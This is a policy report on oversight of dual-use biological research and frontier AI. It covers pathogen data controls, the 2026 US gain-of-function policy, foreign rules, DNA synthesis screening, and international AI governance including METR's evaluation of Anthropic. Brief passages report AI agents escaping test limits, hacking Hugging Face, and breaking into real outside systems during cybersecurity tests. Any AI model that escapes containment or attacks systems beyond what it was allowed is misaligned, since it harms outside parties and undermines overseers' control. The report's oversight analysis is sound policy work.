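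Once a user has downloaded a model, the developer depends on a licence agreement to stop them from sharing it. Such agreements are hard to enforce, especially abroad. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A small university laboratory may also struggle to keep checking applicants after the student who built the tool has left. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to support platforms that can check applicants for many developers.

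### The coronavirus genome

The release of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 is a hard test for data controls because the information was immediately useful, but nobody yet knew how serious the outbreak was. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had sequenced the virus by 5 January, but Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish on the new disease without permission. On 10 January (UTC), Zhang's Australian collaborator Edward Holmes posted the genome on a public website with Zhang's agreement. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" within two days.

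On 13 January WHO published a protocol for a diagnostic test that a Berlin team had designed without a sample of the virus. The same day Thailand confirmed the first known case outside China, after scientists there had matched a traveller's virus to the published sequence. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine on 16 March. A Swiss team also used the published sequence to rebuild the virus from synthetic DNA in February. An attacker gained little from being able to build this virus, because it was already spreading from person to person, but the same ability would be alarming for an extinct virus.

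Under Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, the genome alone would probably have been at level 1. A scientist already registered with a database might have lost very little time. Flu researchers were used to such a system because GISAID, a database that later held millions of coronavirus genomes, requires users to register and accept its terms.

The larger problem would have come in the following weeks, when laboratories began measuring how the virus enters human cells and which changes help it evade antibodies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia researcher, suggests that such studies could have fallen into level 3 or 4. Vaccine developers and public health officials needed some of the same data.

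Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this and want governments to lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The *Science* version suggests expert panels could grant such exceptions. According to the essay, though, a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before its first meeting.

How soon the exemption takes effect depends on its trigger. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. An exemption tied to the emergency would have started about three weeks after the genome's release, and one tied to the word "pandemic" would have started two months after it. China had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia by 31 December. If such a report had automatically lifted the restrictions, with a panel able to reimpose them on particular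 data, nobody would have had to wait for a meeting. But some hazardous data might become public before the panel acted, and the panel could not take it back.

Even routine checks can cause long delays. On 28 December 2019, two weeks before Zhang's genome became public, Lili Ren, a virologist in Beijing, submitted a nearly identical one to GenBank, an American public database. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical information, received no answer and never published the genome, according to records that a US congressional committee released in 2024. The check had nothing to do with security, but a security check would add another step where a submission could stall. It could also give a government that wanted to hide an outbreak a respectable reason for withholding the data.

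### Who vouches for a foreign researcher

Managed access requires someone to confirm that an applicant is genuine. When the applicant is in the same country, a database's staff can telephone the university, check a grant with the funder and rely on the courts if the applicant lied. When the applicant is abroad, the staff may not know whether the institution is real, whether its safety committee is independent or whether anyone would punish a breach.

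Trusting famous institutions is the easiest way to choose recipients, but Carter and Butchello warn that it favours rich universities over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the global South. They recommend flexible criteria and a human reviewer. Besides being unfair, the bias is a practical problem because outbreaks often begin in countries with few famous laboratories. Countries shut out of the data might also stop sending samples, as in the bird flu dispute.

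Governments could vouch for their own scientists, but they also run weapons programmes. A government might approve a military researcher under a civilian title, or refuse to approve a scientist whose findings embarrassed it. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body for genetics, has developed a digital "passport" that lets an institution confirm a researcher's status to databases elsewhere. The passport makes this confirmation harder to forge, but the database still has to decide whether to trust the institution that gave it.

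Access rules tend to revert to nationality when trust is lost. Researchers who want controlled human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health must explain their project and get approval. In April 2025 the agency also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, whatever the project. Such a rule is simple and may block some state programmes, but it also excludes honest scientists and gives their governments a reason to build databases that Americans can't use.

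Data that is already public is a more basic limit. Pannu told Axios that "we shouldn't be posting" the riskiest datasets "anonymously on the internet" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*). But a great many virus sequences are already there, and people have copied them to computers around the world, so Bloomfield and colleagues would control only new data. They add that the scheme can work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopt similar rules, which means the country with the weakest rules limits how well it works.

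Such an agreement would be most useful for large experimental datasets that link changes in a virus to their effects. Producing these datasets requires expertise and equipment and costs much more than copying a sequence, so the countries whose laboratories can make them could control much of the new supply if they acted together. But each country would have to act before its laboratories published the data.

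## National rules for risky biology and the gaps between them

Scientists can sometimes go abroad to do work that their own country doesn't allow. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, wanted to help a couple whose two children had died of an inherited disease. He planned to move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, a procedure American regulators had not approved. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, Zhang said, there were no rules. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

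Harmonisation means making different countries' rules cover roughly the same experiments, so that scientists cannot simply take barred work elsewhere. It also matters for funders, because money crosses borders too. An American company paid for the horsepox project, a Canadian university carried it out and a German supplier made the DNA.

Nobody has systematically counted how often dangerous pathogen research moves to a country with looser rules. The case for harmonising the rules therefore rests more on the gaps between them than on proof that many scientists exploit those gaps.

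### The American rules before 2026

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Funding resumed in 2017, with a panel in the health department to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals. That panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*. The panel received few proposals because the agencies that funded the research also decided which ones to send.

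A 2024 policy merged these rules with the older ones on dual-use research of concern, but it left that decision with the funding agencies. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to write a replacement within 120 days. Two days later NIH stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it announced it would suspend existing ones.

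The suspensions went badly. In July 2025 NIH listed 40 projects, many of them on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and hardly any on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long campaigned against gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the officials in charge of virology grants had failed to report the dangerous projects. This is an opponent's accusation, but other critics of such research also thought the list was wrong. A rule that relies on people to identify risky projects they run or fund can fail without anyone openly breaking it.

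The White House missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy by more than ten months. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and officials released it on 28 July.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and defines it with a two-part test. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". In general terms, the outcomes are:

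1. making an agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it hardier or better at spreading
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. re-creating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

These resemble the seven types of experiment in the earlier rules, but they now apply to any biological agent that can cause harm, not only those on a short list. The second part of the test keeps the ban from covering much ordinary microbiology. It counts consequences such as overwhelmed hospitals, lost farm exports and damage to national security or the environment. The U.S. Government also includes information hazards, so an experiment confined to a secure laboratory could still fail the test because of what people could learn from its results.

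A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes but is not likely enough to do so to be banned. Agencies may fund it after a review. The policy gives some guidance on the category's lower limit. Relevant experts must see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy does not define "substantial risk", the threshold at which research is banned.

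This boundary matters a lot to a virologist who wants to alter a bird flu protein to learn which animals the virus can infect. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could complicate the rules, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary by SEJ, an association of environmental journalists.

In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. The U.S. Government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against bioterrorism. Under a footnote to the policy, reviewers should also weigh a project's contribution to such products against its possible harm. But the policy's opening paragraphs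 describe research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", and reviewers will have to reconcile that with the footnote.

### Who reviews a proposal

A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, a review committee at the researcher's institution helps prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and the policy encourages institutions to add people from the local community. A named official at the institution then certifies that the application is truthful.

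If the funding agency is still interested, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that it involves no dangerous gain-of-function research. It may also restrict access to the laboratory, strengthen computer security or require the researcher to warn a journal before submitting a paper.

The plan then goes to a single independent review board for the whole federal government, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. Agency heads can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, in a declared health or farming emergency or for projects critical to national security. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised NIH on the policy, told Britschgi that officials had argued over whether parts of the government could bypass the process on security grounds. The final text does not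 exempt national security projects from review.

The main fault of the 2017 panel was that it depended wholly on what others chose to send it. The board may also audit, each year, up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declared that their work was not a concern. Researchers who unexpectedly produce a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution can lose its current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones over a violation. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the law against defrauding the government, so a false certificate could lead to a lawsuit.

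Still, the board is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials may sit on it alongside outside experts, and it only makes recommendations. Two bills introduced in March 2025 would instead create an independent board with the power to approve the funding, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. A Senate committee passed one of them 11 to 2 that July. The full Senate had not yet voted on it in spring 2026, according to *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill.

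### What the policy leaves out

The ban applies only to federal money, so private money can still pay for the same experiment. An institution that receives federal funds for life sciences must look for such projects and report them to its main funding agency every year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. A company with no federal funding doesn't have to report them, but ignoring the policy may count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would take an act of Congress, and has assigned a working group to explore options for private research.

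Purely computational research is also outside the ban. A scientist may use federal money to build a model that designs new forms of a biological agent, unless a foreign organisation on the government's list of concern is involved. The policy takes effect when a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. This leaves most useful software unrestricted, but someone who copies a published model or design may work in a laboratory that the policy does not cover. For now, the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports.

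Much of the system may not exist yet. Counting from 20 July, the review board was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' detailed guidance by 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, which would be 16 January 2027. By early December there was no sign of a public announcement of either, but agencies may have appointed members or drafted guidance without publicity. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every project that the agency had flagged on hold, including harmless ones, until its own requirements are ready, so a project suspended in July 2025 could by then have waited 17 months.

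NIH is rewriting its laboratory safety rules at the same time. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering all biological hazards, including those that involve no genetic engineering, to replace the guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar conference. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

### China, Europe and the United Kingdom

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021 and applies to research regardless of who funds it. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and leaves ministries to decide what belongs in each group. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or register it. Anyone who does prohibited research faces a fine of at least one million yuan, and officials can ban the people responsible from such work for ten years or for life. The law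 also requires buyers to register certain equipment and biological materials, and forbids private individuals to own them.

China's law is much stronger on paper than the American policy, which can only withhold money. Outsiders cannot easily compare how the two work in practice, because Chinese authorities publish little about which projects they have refused. The prosecution of He Jiankui, before the law existed, showed that the state will punish a scientist who embarrasses it, but not that it can catch dangerous work early.

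China has since added measures that connect biology with AI. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 list seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. These include creating new organisms that could seriously affect health or the environment, and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for use where safety or health is at risk. A national AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, warns that models could spread knowledge useful for biological weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties.

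The European Union has no general law on dual-use research. Its directive on genetically modified microbes sorts work into four classes by risk and requires a national authority's consent for the most dangerous. The directive has been fairly successful in harmonising rules across countries, and laboratories in Lisbon and Helsinki use the same four classes. But it was written to prevent infections and leaks, so an inspector asks whether the organism could escape and has no duty to ask whether someone could misuse the published result. Other EU rules protect laboratory workers and control exports.

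Member states can go further. Since 2009, Denmark has required a licence to hold listed biological agents and some related equipment, and a government biosecurity centre inspects companies and universities. Germany relies more on its scientific bodies, which have encouraged universities and institutes to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research.

The United Kingdom still uses the four risk classes it adopted as a member of the European Union. Laboratories must notify the safety regulator of work with modified organisms and wait for its consent if the work falls in the riskiest classes. Under a law passed after the attacks of September 2001, they must also tell the government if they hold listed pathogens, and the police can inspect their security and ask who has access. Public funders ask most of the questions about misuse.

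| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven outcomes, any harmful agent | All biotechnology research, in three risk groups | Modified microbes; listed agents in some states, such as Denmark | Modified organisms and listed pathogens |
| Legal force | Condition of federal funding | National law with fines and bans | EU directives, enforced through national law | National law, plus funders' conditions on misuse |
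| Private funding | Allowed; some institutions must report it | Covered | Covered | Covered, except by funders' conditions |
| Purely computational work | Allowed, unless a listed foreign entity is involved | Unclear; some AI systems need ethics review | Outside the safety rules; export law may apply | Outside the safety rules; export law may apply |

If Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam proposed its 2011 bird flu experiments today, NIH could not fund them, because they aimed to make a virus spread between mammals. A Dutch funder or a private foundation still could. Dutch regulators would examine the laboratory's containment and might again require an export licence for the finished paper, but no European law would require anyone to assess the risk of misuse before the work began. A Chinese team with Chinese funding would face different officials and probably a different definition of high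 risk.

The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which NTI and Johns Hopkins University compiled with the research firm Economist Impact, covered 195 countries. In 94% of them, it found no law or agency overseeing dual-use research, nor even evidence of a national assessment of such research. The index relies on public documents, so it may miss unpublished rules.

A second survey from 2021, by Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University, covered the 23 countries that had or were planning laboratories at the highest level of containment. Only Australia, Canada and the United States had national policies for overseeing dual-use research. Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had partial arrangements, such as funders' requirements. These results are more worrying than the first survey's, because a country without high-containment laboratories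 may not need an elaborate system. Both surveys are now five years old, and China's law was new when they appeared.

### The WHO framework

WHO published its guidance framework in September 2022, partly to help countries that had no oversight system. Under the framework, governments should assess their own risks, choose a responsible body and adopt laws or policies that fit those risks. Research institutions should review projects and train staff, funders should check for potential misuse before they award money, and publishers should have a procedure for handling worrying papers. The framework includes checklists for each group and worked scenarios that a ministry can use to find gaps in its system.

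The framework lets each country decide how strict to be, which makes it acceptable to governments with very different laws and laboratories. It gives them a common vocabulary and list of duties but no common threshold, so two countries can both follow it and still treat the same experiment differently.

No country has to follow the WHO framework, which is technical advice that no government signed. WHO can create binding rules, as it has for reporting outbreaks, but member states must adopt them through the World Health Assembly. WHO has no inspectors for research laboratories and no money to withhold from a country that ignores the advice.

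There is little evidence about how the WHO framework is used. WHO has appointed an advisory group on dual-use research and continues to publish supporting material, but there is no public count of countries that have changed a law or refused a project because of the framework. In 2026 WHO acknowledged that no international standard exists for weighing risks and benefits, which suggests that progress has been slow. The framework can do little where a government doesn't want rules, and is probably most useful to a health ministry that wants to write them but lacks the staff to start from scratch.

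### Whether to fund partners abroad

The American policy is stricter than WHO's approach because it withholds funding. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", a label that American officials apply to China among others. Nor may they fund research elsewhere abroad by institutions and individuals on a list that was due by 17 November. As written, the ban covers studies of butterflies as well as bat viruses. In other countries, agencies may fund research that could pose a threat only after checking that the institution can meet American standards of oversight.

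Supporters of these limits point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity, which passed part of it to the institute for research on bat coronaviruses. Britschgi describes some of this work as gain-of-function research that continued through the 2014 pause and never went to the review panel. NIH officials long denied that the work met the definition then in force. Whether any research at the institute played a part in the COVID-19 pandemic remains disputed.

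Whatever that answer, the case against funding such work is that an American funder was paying for research under looser conditions than it would have expected at home, and could not find out afterwards exactly what had happened. Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus research, told *Science* in 2020 that her team had done it at the second and third of four safety levels. American laboratories generally used the third for comparable experiments. In 2021 NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks and did not get them.

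Critics of the limits reply that scientists learn safe practice from one another, so cutting contacts also reduces training. The Wuhan case also partly supports them. French specialists helped the institute build its maximum-containment laboratory, and some of the staff trained in Lyon and in Galveston, Texas. When American diplomats visited in January 2018, scientists there told them that the laboratory was short of trained technicians. Washington would not have heard this from an institute with no American partners, but none of these contacts secured access to the notebooks.

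A ban on American funding for unsafe work abroad does not stop the work. China has plenty of its own research money, and a laboratory that loses an American grant no longer has to meet the grant's conditions. Ebright, a critic of the Wuhan research, warned in 2025 against a policy aimed only at China, because a virus that escaped from an American laboratory would be just as deadly. The final policy avoids that mistake by also banning the most dangerous work in the United States.

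The limits are easier to defend for experiments on dangerous pathogens than for the whole of biology. The policy's definition of research is broad enough to include funding to build or renovate high-containment laboratories, so American funds cannot pay for a safer laboratory in a country of concern. A similar problem could arise in a poor country friendly to the United States. The prospect of NIH money gives its institutions a good reason to adopt American standards, which is a form of harmonisation, but an institution may need some of that money first to meet them. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the head of each funding agency decides whether a country's oversight is good enough, so two agencies could reach different conclusions.

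Chinese law also reserves riskier biotechnology for organisations established in the country, and it forbids foreign organisations to collect Chinese human genetic material or take it abroad. The American and Chinese governments can each describe their rules as protection, but together the rules leave fewer projects in which scientists from the two countries see inside each other's laboratories.

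### Screening DNA orders

Differences between national rules would matter less if risky projects everywhere had to pass a common checkpoint. In biology, the best candidate is a check on orders by the companies that make DNA. They sell to private and public laboratories in many countries, so checking orders can cover work that no funder or safety committee sees.

The company uses software to compare the ordered sequence with the known sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks more closely, because harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks whether the customer and their institution are real and whether the order fits their work. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, but a customer with no scientific connection almost certainly does not. The company can ask for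 more evidence, refuse the order or alert the authorities.

Industry began screening gene synthesis orders largely on its own. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members, including large Chinese and Western firms, follow a common screening procedure and keep records for at least eight years. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of world production. There is no independent count, and a careless buyer needs only one supplier outside the consortium to avoid its screening.

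Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The checks take specialists' time, which costs money and delays orders, so a firm that skips them can charge less and deliver faster. This is a race of the kind described earlier, and it explains why some of the companies have wanted governments to regulate them.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for makers of synthetic genes that includes requirements to screen orders and customers. IBBIS, a foundation in Geneva, offers free screening software, which removes part of the cost for small firms. The standard and the software have made screening methods reasonably uniform, but ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

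In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other executives and scientists in an open letter asking American lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Nextgov reports that they warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gave only weak support for that fear, but screening would be worthwhile even if AI added no risk, since it also stops people who already have the skill. The signatories from AI companies were asking for a duty that would fall on another industry. That doesn't weaken the argument for screening, but screening is no substitute for safeguards in their own models.

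The United States has so far relied mainly on rules for buyers. A 2024 framework told recipients of federal research money to use only suppliers that screen. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a revised version by early August, and Britschgi found that the White House had missed that deadline too. By November 2026 there was a new national policy. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers, advises organisations to assess how the requirements affect them before the "procurement deadlines arrive". A rule for buyers helps harmonisation because any supplier that wants American university customers has to screen, wherever it is based, but the rule doesn't affect suppliers that sell only to private customers.

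The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would put the duty on sellers and cover the whole EU market, but the European Parliament and national governments must approve it before it becomes binding. The United Kingdom issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. China's register of listed equipment and biological materials makes some purchases traceable, which helps investigators but is not the same as checking every sequence. When the open letter appeared, none of the four seems to have had a general law in force requiring every DNA maker to screen every order.

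DNA screening is still the closest thing biology has to a working shared checkpoint. Companies on three continents already use much the same method, and a few governments could reach most of the rest by closing their markets to suppliers that don't screen, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. It is harder to judge how much danger screening removes, because companies publish little about the orders they refuse. Checks may also have to extend beyond suppliers, because some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make DNA on site, with no order for a supplier to inspect. Rules for these machines would have to apply to their manufacturers and buyers.

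## Shared oversight of AI research

Biologists usually have to buy DNA from a supplier, and outsiders can check those purchases. A frontier AI company does its most advanced research on computers it controls, publishes little of it, and may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Rivals can still acquire the company's know-how by hiring its staff or, once the model is released, by distilling it (training their own model on its outputs). Governments mostly know what the company tells them, and foreign governments may find out later than the company's own government.

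In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science committee, was still asking the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such incidents, in a letter published by the House of Commons (2026).

### Summits, testers and scientific panels

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, though leading companies agreed to "deepen access" to their models.

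At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. The promises gave nobody the power to check whether the companies kept them.

The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from safety. *Beyond the Binary* counts 64 signatories to its declaration, but the United States and Britain did not sign. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on spreading AI's benefits, and the United States, Britain and China all endorsed its declaration.

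Before the Bletchley summit, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that AI was advancing so fast that countries would need to meet regularly, according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). They have done so, but the gaps between summits have grown from about seven months to nine and then twelve.

Government testing institutes have their own forum, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China is not a member. Members run the same tests on the same model and compare results, so that one country can rely on another's findings without repeating the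 work. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, so an institute's access depends on its own country's law or the developer's consent.

The *International AI Safety Report* also grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and by international bodies. It summarises the evidence without recommending particular policies. The second full edition came out in February 2026, without the backing of the United States. Two shorter updates had already come out in late 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The experts work mainly from published evidence, so even with more frequent updates they cannot assess what companies keep private.

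The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar job and a broader mandate from governments. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel reports once a year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member. The UN scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

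| Mechanism | Who takes part | How often | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Every 7 to 12 months so far | Nothing |
| Network of testing institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Joint tests at irregular intervals | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with government-nominated advisers | Yearly, with some updates | Nothing |
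| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly | Nothing |
| UN global dialogue | All UN members | Yearly | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a covered model in the EU | Continuously | Documents, access to models, changes, withdrawal and fines |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The evaluator METR lists a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. An expert report finished in February could not cover any of these models. Yearly reports can give governments a common account of the risks, but a government deciding what to do about a particular model needs test results within days or weeks.

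### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same duties.

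The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model or its source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it from that market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

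It is less clear whether these powers cover tests inside a company. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reported that by October the Commission had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered such work. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

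The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A company whose agent escaped can argue that it had planned a simulation, not a real-world test. The Commission can answer that the agent attacked real computers, and that the Act covers real-world testing to protect people outside the laboratory. It can also cite its own guidance, under which a model's life begins with its main training run and developers of the riskiest models are expected to manage the dangers from then on.

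The Commission's position is stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe, since the exclusion covers only work before release. It is much weaker if a company uses the model only to speed up its own research in California. The threat of losing the European market also matters less in that case, because the company is not trying to sell the model. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release is inadequate.

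### The voluntary American arrangement

The US executive order of June 2026 invites, but does not legally require, companies to show new models to the government before release. This arrangement has two advantages over the European one. The government can see a model before it reaches the market, and companies may be more open with officials who are not collecting evidence for a fine. However, the company that most needs checking can decline to take part.

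Washington has stronger tools, and days later it used export controls against Anthropic's models. Companies may therefore find it hard to treat the invitation as purely voluntary. By October Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

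### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One such evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could outrun any oversight process.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

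The evaluators received figures on the main training stages and the computing power each used, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

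The evaluators' main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. They suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

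Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

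The published numbers are good evidence that progress has accelerated, but much weaker evidence of how large the acceleration is. Benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of them. The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders cannot work out from the published data.

Access still revealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a threshold in its safety policy, which the public could not have known. In an August risk report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is about where the policy sets the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

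In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read its public version as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

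The assessment also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising a company's redactions. It also disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but an inspector with a legal right of entry could criticise a company without risking future access.

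### Evidence that would help rivals

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

Overseers may need exactly the information that would most intensify the race. Measuring which step in training holds back progress would help a regulator judge whether research is about to speed up again, but it would also help a rival decide where to put its researchers. Other companies can learn even from the published headline that using AI for research is producing results.

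But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, gave both reasons in a letter to the British parliament's business committee on 4 December. White refused to send the committee the full assessment, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify refusing to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. He also said that the refusal strengthened concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety. His distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is sound, though politicians would need technical advisers to interpret the data, and each extra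 reader makes a leak more likely. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress use its power to compel Anthropic to hand over the evidence.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a stronger case for publication. Where a reliable test exists, an inspector can report a pass or a fail without publishing the details. But there is no settled method for measuring whether people might lose control of an AI system, so one evaluator's verdict is of little use unless other experts can examine the reasoning. Experience supports this, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team could have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

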